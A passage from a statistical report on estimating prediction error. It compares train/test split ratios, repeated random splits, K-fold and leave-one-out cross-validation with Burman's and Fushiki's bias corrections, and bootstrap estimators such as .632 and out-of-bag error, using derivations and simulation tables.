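The solution is a training-to-test ratio of √d to 1. This gives 50:50 for one parameter, 76:24 for ten, 80:20 for 16 and 90:10 for 81. Other work has found similar square-root rules. *Sample Observed Effects* (2021) cites Guyon's 1997 scaling law, in which the held-out fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of free parameters. In *Holdout Cross-Validation for Large Non-Gaussian Covariance Matrix Estimation Using Weingarten Calculus*, Lamrani, Collins and Bouchaud (2025) find that the best ratio of all data to test data grows with the square root of the dimension. But they use the held-out data to help estimate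 a covariance matrix, not to evaluate a finished model.

An analyst needs to know d to apply the rule. Joseph suggests finding it by expanding the predictors into many candidate terms, selecting among them on the full dataset, and counting those that remain. For 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, this gave 41 parameters and a test share of 13.5%, which Joseph rounded down to 10% in case the selected model was too simple. With 10% held out, kernel ridge regression had the lowest errors of four methods over 30 splits, and it also did best with 50:50 splits. Random forests and Gaussian process regression swapped ranks between the two split ratios.

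Joseph's criterion penalizes the full risk of the model fitted to the training set. That penalty is harder to justify if the analyst then refits on all the data, as Joseph recommends, because the first model matters only through the bias of its score. The result also depends on weighting the squared mean and the variance equally. If the variance counts four times as much, the ratio becomes √(d/4) to 1, and the split for ten parameters changes from 76:24 to 61:39.

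### The weight on the variance

The 2025 proposal by McAlinn and Takanashi also weights its two terms equally, the loss net of noise and the variance of its estimate. They chose a weight of one for simplicity and note that any other weight would be equivalent to changing the noise variance σ² in their variance formula.

The difficulty is that the two terms have different units. If the outcome is a length in centimetres, the squared-error loss is in cm² and its variance is in cm⁴, so the best split depends on the unit of measurement. For the ten-predictor regression with 100 cases, their sum is proportional to

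(1 + 4σ²/m) / (89 − m),

where m is the number of test cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the sum is lowest at m = 15. If the analyst records the same data in millimetres, σ² becomes 100 and the best test set has 42 cases. In decimetres it has two. Mean squared error has no such problem, because squared bias and variance have the same units.

McAlinn and Takanashi acknowledge that σ² depends on the scale of the outcome and suggest standardising it. This settles the unit but gives no reason why one unit of variance should count as much as one unit of loss. In their linear regression on 4,177 abalone (a kind of shellfish), raising σ² from 0.01 to 1 moves the best test size from 221 to 951. (Their printed formula gives about 1,200 rather than 951, which corresponds to half the variance in that formula.) They recommend trying a range of values for σ² and reporting which splits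 remain close to the best, which is more defensible than any single answer from the formula.

Their variance also leaves out most of the noise in an ordinary test score. In the regression example with 15 test cases, the loss net of noise has a standard deviation of 0.19. Analysts cannot observe the noise and subtract it, so the score they compute has a standard deviation of about 0.42. When two models are tested on the same cases, the squared noise is identical for both and cancels from the difference. The criterion is therefore better suited to comparing models than to reporting how well one of them performs.

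### Averaging many random splits

An analyst who can afford more training runs can repeat the random split and average the scores. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, show that if one split has variance v, and the scores from two splits of the same data have correlation ρ, the average of J splits has variance

v (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

The second term vanishes as J grows, but the first remains because all the splits reuse the same cases. Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the test share of the data. With 80/20 splits this is 0.2, so 15 splits cut the standard deviation roughly in half, and infinitely many would cut it to 45% of its original value. Burman's formula for linear regression gives the same reduction, equal to that from testing on all 100 cases instead of 20. In their simulations, Nadeau and Bengio found little benefit beyond 15 splits.

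The simple interval for a single test set does not apply to an average over repeated splits. Raschka recommends repeating the split and computing an interval from the separate runs, but the runs are not independent, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Baygin and colleagues drew 20 random test sets of 18 cases from their constructed data and got a mean accuracy of 87.8% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Dividing by √20, as if the runs were independent, gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Nadeau and Bengio's correction instead multiplies the standard deviation by √(1/J + m/t), where J is the number of splits and m and t are the numbers of test and training cases, which gives 2.5 points.

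The correction is approximate, since the true ρ may be higher or lower than the test share, but leaving it out can be much worse. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition dataset and ran significance tests at the 10% level. Tests that ignored the overlap between splits rejected true hypotheses far more than 10% of the time.

Burman's simulations showed that repeating the split does not reduce the bias. Raschka classified iris flowers by their three nearest neighbours and averaged the accuracy over 50 splits for each training set size. The mean accuracy was 95% when training on half the data and 96% when training on nine tenths, a small increase, as expected with more training data.

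## The case for cross-validation

Repeated random splits use the cases unevenly. After five random 80/20 splits, about a third of the cases (0.8⁵) have never been in a test set, while some have been in several. Five-fold cross-validation also trains five models on 80% of the data each, but it tests each case exactly once, on the one model trained without it, and uses that case to train the other four.

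Cross-validation gives a more precise estimate than repeated random splitting for the same amount of computation. In Burman's leading-order formula for linear regression, the average over J random splits has 1 + t/(Jm) times the variance of cross-validation, where t and m are the numbers of training and test cases. Five 80/20 splits therefore have 1.8 times the variance of 5-fold cross-validation, and ten 90/10 splits have 1.9 times the variance of 10-fold. Adding more 80/20 splits brings the variance closer to that of 5-fold cross-validation but, to leading order, never below it.

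Testing on each fold in turn leaves the bias the same as for a single split with the same training share. That bias is about a/((K − 1)n) with K folds and a/(n(n − 1)) with leave-one-out. The K scores depend on one another, but this does not affect the expected value of their average. In the ten-predictor regression with 100 cases, the estimates average 1.127 with 10-fold cross-validation and 1.114 with leave-one-out, against a true value of 1.112.

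### Burman's correction

Burman proposed estimating the bias from the data and subtracting it. The analyst computes the K-fold error as usual and trains the full-sample model. The analyst then scores the full-sample model and every fold model on all n cases, including the cases they trained on. The corrected estimate is

K-fold error + error of the full-sample model on all n cases − average error of the fold models on all n cases.

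The last two terms measure how much better the full-sample model does than models trained on less data. The algebra shows that this comparison is fair to first order, even though every model was trained on most or all of the cases used to compare them.

Let p be the share of the data that each fold model trains on, which is (K − 1)/K. On its own training cases, a fold model has an average loss of about R(∞) − a/(pn). On the other cases, its average loss is about R(∞) + a/(pn). Over all n cases it therefore averages

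p(R(∞) − a/(pn)) + (1 − p)(R(∞) + a/(pn)) = R(∞) − a/n + (1 − p)a/(pn).

The full-sample model's average error on the same cases is R(∞) − a/n. Subtracting the fold models' average error from this leaves −(1 − p)a/(pn). Adding this difference to the K-fold error cancels its bias, which is (1 − p)a/(pn).

The same argument holds for a single split that trains on a share p of the data, and for the average over any number of such splits, because it doesn't depend on the folds. Burman therefore gave repeated splits the same correction.

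The corrected estimate can also be rearranged as

apparent error of the full-sample model + p × (K-fold error − average apparent error of the fold models).

The bracket estimates the optimism of a model trained on pn cases, which is about 2a/(pn). Multiplying by p gives 2a/n, the optimism of a model trained on all n cases. In this form, the correction only requires the optimism to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The apparent error and the risk do not have to be equally far from R(∞), so the correction can still work when the analyst trains with one loss and reports another.

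For least squares with normal predictors, the corrected estimate averages exactly σ²(1 + pd/(pn − d − 1)), and its bias is (d + 1)/n times the original bias, whatever the number of folds. With ten predictors, the correction removes 89% of the bias for 100 cases and about 99% for 1,000.

For a straight line fitted to data with a normal predictor, Burman gives a bias of 2σ²/((K − 1)n) before the correction and 4σ²/((K − 1)n²) after it. Expanding the exact risk of that model to second order gives the same constants, 2 and 4.

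The next table shows the average of each estimate for the two models compared earlier, the ten-predictor regression and the two-predictor model.

| Folds | Ten predictors | Ten predictors, corrected | Two predictors | Two predictors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.256 | 1.128 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| 5 | 1.145 | 1.116 | 1.129 | 1.123 |
| 10 | 1.127 | 1.114 | 1.125 | 1.123 |
| True R(100) | 1.112 | 1.112 | 1.123 | 1.123 |

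Without the correction, 5-fold and 10-fold cross-validation both rank the smaller model first on average, although the larger one is better to deploy. With the correction, both rank the larger model first. So does leave-one-out, which averages 1.114 for the larger model and 1.123 for the smaller. Two-fold cross-validation ranks the models wrongly even after the correction, and Burman advises against using it.

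*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) describes this preference for small models as overpenalization. The right amount to add to the apparent error is 2a/n, but K-fold cross-validation in effect adds a/n + a/(pn), which is 12.5% too much with five folds and 5.6% too much with ten.

A correction can add noise while it removes bias, but in Burman's simulations it reduced both. These are the results for a straight line fitted to 12 cases from a quadratic relationship, where the true risk averaged 2.57:

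| Method | Bias | Bias, corrected | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.78 | 0.16 | 2.66 | 1.79 |
| 5-fold | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Two random 50/50 splits | 0.74 | 0.14 | 2.59 | 1.78 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.06 | – | 1.41 | – |

The standard deviations are for the difference between the estimate and the risk of the full-sample model. Burman believed that the correction always reduces the variance of K-fold cross-validation but could not prove it in general. The correction needs no extra training if the analyst will fit the full-sample model anyway.

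### Fushiki's weighted average

The apparent error is too low by about 2a/n, and K-fold cross-validation is too high by a/((K − 1)n). Fushiki (2011), in *Estimation of prediction error by using K-fold cross-validation*, therefore looks for a better estimate between the two. If the apparent error gets weight w and the K-fold error gets 1 − w, the biases cancel when

w × 2a/n = (1 − w) × a/((K − 1)n), which gives w = 1/(2K − 1).

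The weight on the apparent error depends only on K, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a. It is 1/9 with five folds and 1/19 with ten. In the ten-predictor regression, the weighted average with five folds is 1.118, slightly further from the true 1.112 than Burman's 1.116. This method is simpler than Burman's because the fold models need no extra scoring. But it assumes that the apparent error and the risk are equally far from R(∞), an assumption Burman's correction doesn't make.

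Fushiki also studied a method that keeps the held-out cases in each training set but gives them a small weight. *交差確認法を用いた予測誤差の推定について* (Fushiki, 2010), a summary in Japanese, gives a formula for this weight, which comes to 8.2% with five folds and 4.5% with ten. It reports averages over 10,000 simulated datasets for a linear regression with 250 coefficients on 1,000 cases, and for a neural network with one hidden layer on 80 cases. All errors are divided by twice the noise variance.

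| Estimate | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.667 | 0.681 |
| 5-fold | 0.727 | 0.793 |
| 5-fold, weighted average | 0.688 | 0.750 |
| 5-fold, held-out cases at a small weight | 0.662 | 0.671 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.667 | 0.688 |

The weighted average removed about two thirds of the bias for the linear regression but less than 40% for the neural network. Eighty cases are probably too few for a first-order correction to work well on the network. The second method was much closer in both problems, though its estimates were slightly too low. For the linear regression, the exact formula for Burman's correction gives about 0.682. Leave-one-out was at least as close as any of the corrected 5-fold estimates, so the main benefit of a correction is getting near leave-one-out with five training runs instead of 80 or 1,000.

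### Stable learners

*On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2022) replaces Burman's smoothness assumption with uniform stability, which means that removing any one of the n training cases changes the loss on any case by at most a small amount. For many support vector machines and regularized regressions, that amount is at most C/n for a constant C.

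This is enough to control the effect of removing one case, but K-fold cross-validation removes n/K cases at a time. If each removal can change the loss by C/n, the changes can add up to about C × ln(K/(K − 1)), which is 0.22C with five folds and 0.11C with ten. This total does not shrink as n grows.

Aghbalou and colleagues show that no vanishing bound on the error of K-fold cross-validation can hold for all stable learners at once. They construct a regularized regression whose penalty falls as the sample size n grows, in a way that keeps the fitted slope drifting. Its K-fold error misses the risk of the full-sample model by nearly 2 ln(K/(K − 1)) on average. However, because the problem they construct changes with n, the result does not show that K-fold cross-validation fails for any particular learner as the data grow. For a regular learner, one more case improves the expected risk by only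 about a/n², far less than stability alone allows.

With Burman's correction, the error of the cross-validation estimate is, with high probability, at most 6C/n plus a random term of order 1/√n. The proof relies on the apparent error of a stable learner being close to its risk, so the bound gives no reason to prefer corrected cross-validation to the apparent error. Iyengar and colleagues argue that K-fold cross-validation never has a bias of smaller order than the apparent error.

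Aghbalou and colleagues also used the correction to choose among 1,000 regularization penalties for support vector machines. They tried three, four and five folds on eight datasets and tested the chosen models on a held-out third of the data. The models chosen with the correction had a lower test error than those chosen without it in all 24 comparisons. On the concrete-strength data, the mean squared error fell from 146.9 to 126.5 with three folds and from 137.1 to 123.6 with five. Many of the other differences were tiny, and the 24 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same eight datasets. The experiment tested model selection, so it is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the estimates.

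### Learners that fit their training data perfectly

Both corrections can make the estimate worse when the optimism does not shrink in proportion to 1/n. Suppose a learner always fits its training cases perfectly, as nearest-neighbour rules and many large neural networks do. The model trained on all n cases then has zero error on them. Each fold model makes errors only on its own held-out fold, so its error on all n cases is 1/K of its error on that fold. Burman's corrected estimate is therefore the K-fold error multiplied by (K − 1)/K.

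Burman's and Fushiki's corrections to cross-validation are badly wrong for the nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels. The rule's risk is 50% at every sample size, so ordinary cross-validation has no bias. With five folds, Burman's correction lowers the average estimate to 40%, and Fushiki's weighted average lowers it to 44%. Before using either correction, an analyst should check that the apparent error, which is measured on the training data, is not close to zero.

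### The cost of K training runs

Cross-validation trains K models and then usually one more for deployment. This is trivial for a regression on 100 patients and prohibitive for a model that takes weeks to train. Leave-one-out is the most expensive version, but some learners have a shortcut. For least squares, the leave-one-out error on a case is

residual / (1 − h),

where the residual comes from the full-sample model and h is the case's leverage, the weight of its own outcome in its fitted value. The analyst only has to fit one model. Wang and Zou, in *Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error*, note that a similar formula for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large slopes) has been known since 1979. In other work they extended the idea to support vector machines with kernels, for which plain leave-one-out takes time proportional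 to n⁴.

The shortcut also lets us estimate the precision of leave-one-out in the ten-predictor regression. The leverages average 10/100, so the leave-one-out estimate is roughly the apparent error divided by 0.9². With noise of variance 1, the apparent error has a standard deviation of √180/100, or 0.134, so the leave-one-out estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.17. A single 80/20 split had a root mean squared error of 0.37, and the best single split had 0.30. The bias of 10-fold cross-validation, 0.014, is about a twelfth of 0.17. For one model on one dataset, testing every case therefore improves the estimate much more than removing the remaining bias would.

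When there is no shortcut, the analyst has to decide how to use a limited number of training runs. By Burman's variance formulas, one round of cross-validation with more folds has lower variance than repeated rounds with fewer folds. Ten training runs are therefore better used for 10-fold cross-validation than for two rounds of 5-fold, though the difference is small. More folds also reduce the bias, which repetition does not.

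### Dependence between the folds

In 10-fold cross-validation on 100 cases, any two models share 80 of their 90 training cases, and each case is in the test set of one model and the training sets of the other nine. A standard error that treats the scores as independent is therefore unreliable, as it is with repeated random splits.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of the variance of the k-fold estimate is unbiased for every distribution. A single test set has an advantage here, because it gives a simple interval for the performance of the split model. The dependence between folds makes it harder to say how precise the cross-validation estimate is, but it does not make that estimate less precise than one from a single split.

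### Does leave-one-out have a higher variance?

A common objection to leave-one-out is that its estimate has a small bias but a large variance. Raschka gives the usual explanation that the n training sets are almost identical, so the resulting errors are highly correlated and averaging them does little to reduce the noise. Baygin and colleagues add that the individual held-out losses can be unstable.

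The explanation is incomplete because 10-fold cross-validation has a similar problem. All ten cases in a fold are tested on the same model, and models from different folds share most of their training data. Going from ten folds to leave-one-out raises the average overlap from 90% to 99%, but it makes each training case less influential, since it is one of 99 instead of one of 90. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that under fairly general conditions these effects cancel to first order, and that leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme.

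A formula that Arlot and Celisse reproduce from Burman gives, for a straight line fitted to 100 cases with noise of variance 1, a standard deviation of 0.156 with two folds, 0.149 with five, 0.148 with ten and 0.147 with leave-one-out. Simulations with fewer cases or more parameters show larger differences in the same direction. The table gives the standard deviation of the difference between the estimate and the risk of the full-sample model.

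| Simulation | 5-fold | 10-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burman, straight line, 12 cases | 1.54 | – | 1.41 |
| Burman, straight line, 24 cases | 0.82 | – | 0.78 |
| Fushiki, linear regression, 1,000 cases | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Fushiki, neural network, 80 cases | 0.243 | 0.268 | 0.195 |

Wang and Zou found very little difference in variance between five folds, ten folds and leave-one-out for a support vector machine trained on 100 cases, though two folds had a much larger variance. They used only 100 simulated datasets, so each estimated variance has an error of about 14%, and they could have missed a small difference. They also quote the conclusion of Zhang and Yang (2015), in *Cross-validation for selecting a model selection procedure*, that leave-one-out "in fact has the smallest variability" for fixed regression models.

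The pattern is similar in density estimation, where the task is to estimate a whole distribution. Arlot and Lerasle (2012), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, found that in some cases the variance depends on the number of folds, K, through the factor 1 + 4/(K − 1). This factor is 5 with two folds, 2 with five, 1.44 with ten and close to 1 with leave-one-out. Five or ten folds give most of the reduction in variance, which supports the usual advice to use that many when computation is limited.

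For smooth models, leave-one-out typically has a slightly lower variance than 10-fold. But it can be much worse for an unstable learner. *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996) defines a learner as unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change its predictors.

An extreme example is a rule that ignores the predictors and always predicts the more common class in its training set. Suppose the labels of 100 cases are coin flips, so the rule's risk is 50%. About 8% of datasets contain 50 cases of each class. In such a dataset, leaving out any case puts its class in the minority, so every prediction is wrong and the leave-one-out estimate is 100%. With 51 cases of one class and 49 of the other, the estimate is 49%. Over all datasets, the leave-one-out estimate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, roughly twice that of 10-fold cross-validation.

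Few analysts would use this rule, but decision trees and methods that select a few variables can also change abruptly when the data change slightly. Arlot and Celisse attribute much of the disagreement in the literature to differences in the stability of learners. They cite simulations in which leave-one-out was highly variable for unstable learners, and others in which the problem disappeared for stable ones.

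The choice of loss matters too. The AUC, a common score for medical models, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A test set of one case contains no such pair, so ordinary leave-one-out cannot estimate the AUC fold by fold. Using more folds can also increase the variance of the AUC estimate, because each fold contains fewer pairs to compare. In simulations with 250 to 1,000 cases, O'Connell and Speiser found that this variance was lower with five folds than with ten.

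## The case for the bootstrap

Every model in cross-validation trains on fewer patients than the deployed model. A bootstrap model trains on the same number as the deployed model, n, but they are drawn with replacement, so some are repeated. The chance that all n draws miss a given patient is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.368, unless n is very small. On average, about 63.2% of patients therefore appear at least once.

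The analyst treats the 100 hospital records as the whole population and a bootstrap sample from them as the training data. The population risk of a model trained on that sample is then its average loss on the 100 records. In this artificial setting, the analyst knows both the risk and the apparent error, and can subtract the apparent error from the risk to get the optimism. If the optimism is about the same size in the real setting, adding it to the apparent error of the model trained on all 100 records gives a good estimate of that model's risk.

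### Five estimates from the same training runs

The bootstrap estimates differ in which scores they use, but they all come from one procedure:

1. Train the full-sample model and record its apparent error, A.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and run the whole learning procedure on it.
3. Score the resulting model on its own bootstrap sample (counting copies), on all n original cases, and on the cases absent from its sample.
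4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average each score. Call the averages S (own sample), O (original data) and U (unseen cases).

| Estimate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap models scored on the original data | O |
| Out-of-bag error | U |
| Optimism bootstrap | A + (O − S) |
| .632 | 0.368A + 0.632U |
| .632+ | (1 − w)A + wU, with w between 0.632 and 1 |

*Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, a set of course notes, illustrates the optimism bootstrap with a regression that explains 40% of the variance in the 1,000 cases it was trained on. The analyst draws 1,000 cases from the original data with replacement, refits the regression, and computes the share of variance it explains in the bootstrap sample and then, with the coefficients unchanged, in the original data. The analyst repeats this about 100 times and subtracts the average difference from 40%. The notes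 apply the same steps to other measures of performance.

The number of bootstrap samples affects the noise in these estimates but not their bias, and it need not be large. Efron considered 25 to 200 adequate. Efron and Tibshirani used 50 in their simulations, where the random choice of samples alone gave the out-of-bag error a standard deviation of about 0.02. Its total standard deviation was about 0.10, and infinitely many samples would have reduced this only to 0.098. With more than 50 cases, 50 bootstrap samples require fewer training runs than leave-one-out cross-validation, unless the leave-one-out estimate can be computed without retraining the learner for each case.

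(Random-forest software uses the name "out-of-bag error" for something slightly different. It averages the predictions of all the trees that did not train on a case, and then scores the average. The out-of-bag error in this report scores each model separately.)

### The first-order bias of each estimate

For smooth parametric learners, the expansion used earlier for splits and for the apparent error also gives the average of each bootstrap score. The target is again the expected risk of the full-sample model, R(∞) + a/n.

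Let θ_b be the parameters fitted to a bootstrap sample. They scatter around the full-sample values θ̂ about as θ̂ scatters around the best values θ*, with covariance Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹/n. The mean loss on the original data is lowest at θ̂, where its expected value is R(∞) − a/n. Moving from θ̂ to θ_b raises this loss by about ½(θ_b − θ̂)ᵀQ(θ_b − θ̂), which averages a/n. The two a/n terms cancel, so O averages R(∞). Scoring bootstrap models on the original data is therefore too optimistic by a/n.

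The bootstrap model also fits the chance features of its own sample. On that sample its loss is about a/n lower than the loss of θ̂, which averages R(∞) − a/n there, as it does on the original data. So S averages R(∞) − 2a/n. The difference O − S is 2a/n, which is the true optimism to first order. Adding it to the apparent error gives

R(∞) − a/n + 2a/n = R(∞) + a/n,

and the first-order bias is gone. The analyst doesn't have to know a, G or Q.

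A case left out of the bootstrap sample has no influence on θ_b, so its expected loss depends only on how far θ_b is from θ*. That difference is the sum of two independent parts, the error of θ̂ and the further error from resampling. Their variances add up to 2Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹/n, twice the variance of θ̂. The out-of-bag error therefore averages R(∞) + 2a/n, which is the expected error of a model trained on n/2 cases and overestimates that of a model trained on all n by a/n.

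A bootstrap sample contains 63.2% of the cases but is worth only 50% of them, because the copies give the cases unequal weights. A patient drawn three times has three times the influence on the fit but provides no more information than a patient drawn once. The effective number of cases is n² divided by the sum of the squared draw counts. Among samples that omit a given patient, this sum averages exactly 2n, so a sample of 100 draws is worth about 50 patients.

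The .632 estimate averages

0.368 × (R(∞) − a/n) + 0.632 × (R(∞) + 2a/n) = R(∞) + 0.896a/n.

The .632 bootstrap estimator underestimates the error by about a tenth of a/n. Weighting the out-of-bag error by exactly two thirds, instead of 0.632, would remove the first-order bias.

We can check these results on the model that always predicts the training mean, for which every average has an exact formula. The last column of the table gives the values for 20 cases with variance 1.

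| Score | First-order average | First-order bias | Exact average, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent error (A) | R(∞) − a/n | −2a/n | 0.950 |
| Bootstrap model on its own sample (S) | R(∞) − 2a/n | −3a/n | 0.903 |
| Bootstrap model on the original data (O) | R(∞) | −a/n | 0.998 |
| Out-of-bag error (U) | R(∞) + 2a/n | +a/n | 1.100 |
| Optimism bootstrap | R(∞) + a/n | 0 | 1.045 |
| .632 | R(∞) + 0.896a/n | −0.104a/n | 1.045 |
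| Risk of the full-sample model | R(∞) + a/n | – | 1.050 |

With 20 cases, the optimism bootstrap and .632 both give estimates that are 0.005 too low. The optimism bootstrap's bias is −2/n² here and .632's is −0.104/n, so ten times as many cases would reduce the first by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

Efron reached similar conclusions by a different method, decomposing the loss into the separate and joint effects of the training cases. The optimism bootstrap again has a bias of order 1/n², and the out-of-bag error nearly equals the average error from repeatedly training on one half of the data and testing on the other. In four simulations, the correlation between these two error estimates ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

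Those simulations used error rates, which are not smooth, and only 14 or 20 cases, so the other first-order results held only roughly. O exceeds the apparent error by a/n and the optimism is 2a/n, so O should recover half of the optimism. With two predictors and 14 cases, it recovered 0.024 of 0.093, about a quarter. The derivation implies that .632 recovers 95% of the optimism. Efron put its leading term at between 84% and 102%, and warned that the figure is not guaranteed to be near 100%.

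### Cases drawn once, twice or not at all

The model's loss on a case depends on how many times that case appears in the bootstrap sample. For the ten-predictor regression with 100 cases, we can approximate this dependence by letting the numbers of cases and predictors grow together, with ten cases per predictor. In that limit, the squared error on a case drawn k times equals the squared error on a case that was not drawn, divided by (1 + 0.124k)².

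| Times drawn | Share of cases | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.65 |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 0.53 |

The first row is the out-of-bag error, and the average over all the rows is O, about 1.00. S counts each case k times, where k is the number of times it was drawn, so the estimated optimism, O − S, is the average of (1 − k) × loss. If the loss fell linearly with k, the estimated optimism would almost exactly equal the drop in loss per additional draw.

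In this regression the true optimism is 0.212 and the estimated optimism is 0.194. The optimism bootstrap's estimate of the risk averages about 1.09, which is about 0.02 below the true risk of 1.112. The .632 estimate averages about 1.11. It is closer here despite its first-order bias, because the second-order terms are still large with ten cases per predictor. The 10-fold cross-validation estimate was 0.014 too high.

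Efron traced the shortfall of the optimism bootstrap mainly to curvature in this relationship. In all five experiments described below, the error rate fell steeply from zero appearances to one and less steeply from one to two. This pattern usually lowers the estimated optimism, most of all when the model can fit a case almost perfectly after a single appearance.

### Efron's five experiments

The main attraction of the bootstrap in 1983 was its low variance. Efron compared it with leave-one-out cross-validation in five simulations of two-class classification. Four used a linear discriminant, with either two or five normally distributed predictors and either 14 or 20 cases. The classes differed only in the mean of the first predictor, by one standard deviation in the two-predictor problems and two in the five-predictor problems. The fifth simulation used stepwise logistic regression, which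 adds predictors one at a time by significance tests, with four candidate predictors and 20 cases. Each of the first four simulations had 100 datasets, and the fifth had 171.

The next table gives the average estimate of the optimism, with its standard deviation in brackets. For cross-validation and .632, the estimated optimism is the estimated error rate minus the apparent error.

| Experiment | True optimism | Leave-one-out | Optimism bootstrap | .632 |
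|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 predictors, 14 cases | .096 | .091 (.073) | .080 (.028) | .076 (.035) |
| 2 predictors, 20 cases | .059 | .067 (.070) | .061 (.020) | .059 (.032) |
| 5 predictors, 14 cases | .184 | .170 (.094) | .103 (.031) | .152 (.038) |
| 5 predictors, 20 cases | .130 | .139 (.070) | .086 (.025) | .112 (.035) |
| Stepwise, 20 cases | .098 | .113 (.120) | .083 (.022) | .080 (.042) |

Leave-one-out was nearly unbiased, but its standard deviation was 2.6 to 5.5 times that of the optimism bootstrap. The bootstrap's bias was small with two predictors but large with five. With five predictors and 14 cases, its estimate of the optimism was little more than half the true value.

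The mean squared errors below are for estimates of the error rate of the model trained on the full sample. "No correction" reports the apparent error as is. The "ideal constant" adds the true average optimism to the apparent error, which an analyst could do only by knowing the data distribution.

| Experiment | No correction | Leave-one-out | Optimism bootstrap | .632 | Ideal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
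| 2 predictors, 14 cases | .0221 | .0206 | .0179 | .0138 | .0129 |
| 2 predictors, 20 cases | .0134 | .0148 | .0122 | .0095 | .0099 |
| 5 predictors, 14 cases | .0432 | .0216 | .0210 | .0126 | .0099 |
| 5 predictors, 20 cases | .0249 | .0126 | .0136 | .0094 | .0080 |
| Stepwise, 20 cases | .0184 | .0280 | .0118 | .0097 | .0088 |

The .632 estimate had the lowest error of the three methods in every experiment, and with two predictors and 20 cases its error was also lower than the ideal constant's. Leave-one-out had a higher error than no correction in two of the five experiments. But no method was accurate with so little data. In the first experiment, the root mean squared error was 14.4 percentage points for leave-one-out, 13.4 for the optimism bootstrap, 11.7 for .632 and 11.4 for the ideal constant. Most of this error comes from variation in the optimism, which had a standard deviation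 of 11.3 points across datasets.

Squared bias accounts for only .0003 of the optimism bootstrap's squared error of .0179 in the first experiment. A bigger problem is that the estimate tended to be low when the true optimism was high, with a correlation of −0.64. When the classes happen to look well separated in a sample, the apparent error is too low and the true optimism is large. But the bootstrap samples are drawn from the same well-separated data, so the estimated optimism is small. The correlation for .632 was close to zero, which Efron considered the main reason for its success.

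In the third experiment, the optimism bootstrap's bias was large enough to matter. The squared bias made up nearly a third of the method's mean squared error and cancelled almost all the benefit of its having lower variance than leave-one-out.

Efron also tried three ways to remove this bias:

- **Double bootstrap.** This uses a second level of resampling to estimate the bias of the first. In the third experiment its average was exactly right, at .184, but its standard deviation rose from .031 to .054 and its mean squared error fell only from .0210 to .0190.
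- **Out-of-bag difference.** This estimates the optimism by U − O, which is also 2a/n to first order. It averaged .176, with a mean squared error of .0167.
- **Randomized bootstrap.** This sometimes flips a case's label when drawing it, with a probability between 10% and 90% that depends on the fitted model. It averaged .147 and had a mean squared error of .0129, almost as low as that of .632.

The experiments cover a narrow range of problems, and Efron recommended the .632 estimator only with caution because its success might have been due to chance. With 100 cases, all the methods came much closer to the ideal constant, though leave-one-out and the optimism bootstrap were still noticeably the worst.

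### Why averaging over resamples reduces the variance

Leave-one-out has low variance for smooth models, as the earlier sections showed, but it did poorly in these experiments because zero-one loss makes its estimate jump. Each case contributes either 0 or 1, so with 14 cases, a slight move of the decision boundary past one case changes the estimate by 7 percentage points. The out-of-bag error averages the loss on each case over many models, some of which get it right and some wrong, so each case's contribution changes gradually.

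The rule that always predicts the more common training class shows how much this can matter. With 100 coin-flip labels, changing one label could move its leave-one-out error estimate from 49% to 100%. Its out-of-bag error is about 54% in both cases if the rule breaks ties at random. Leaving out one case from a 50–50 dataset gives the other class a majority of only one, and a bootstrap sample of the remaining cases often reverses that majority.

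Efron and Tibshirani describe the out-of-bag error as a smoothed version of leave-one-out cross-validation. In 24 simulated and real classification problems, its standard deviation was always lower than that of leave-one-out, with a median ratio of 0.79. Leave-one-out would need about 60% more data to achieve the same reduction. They expected little difference with squared error and continuous predictions, which are already smooth. The bootstrap's advantage in variance therefore applies mostly to error rates and unstable learners.

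Efron and Tibshirani also tried to remove the upward bias of the out-of-bag error. One method resamples the bootstrap samples, which reduces the share of distinct cases from 63.2% to about 50.2%, and then extrapolates linearly to 100%. The corrected estimate is 3.83 times the original out-of-bag error minus 2.83 times the out-of-bag error after the second resampling. These large multipliers also magnify the noise. The less biased versions lost about half of the reduction in variance, and Efron and Tibshirani judged that the lower bias did not justify this loss.

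### Nearest neighbours and random labels

The optimism bootstrap can fail completely when a learner memorises its training data. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule has an apparent error of zero on coin-flip labels, but its true error rate is 50%.

A bootstrap model also makes no errors on its own sample, so S is zero. On the original data it gets every case in its sample right and half of the absent cases wrong, so O is 0.368 × 0.5, or 0.184. The optimism bootstrap therefore gives

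0 + (0.184 − 0) = 0.184.

The out-of-bag error is 0.5, which is correct. The .632 estimate is 0.632 × 0.5, or 0.316, because it puts 36.8% of its weight on an apparent error of zero. Estimating the optimism by U − O also gives 0.316.

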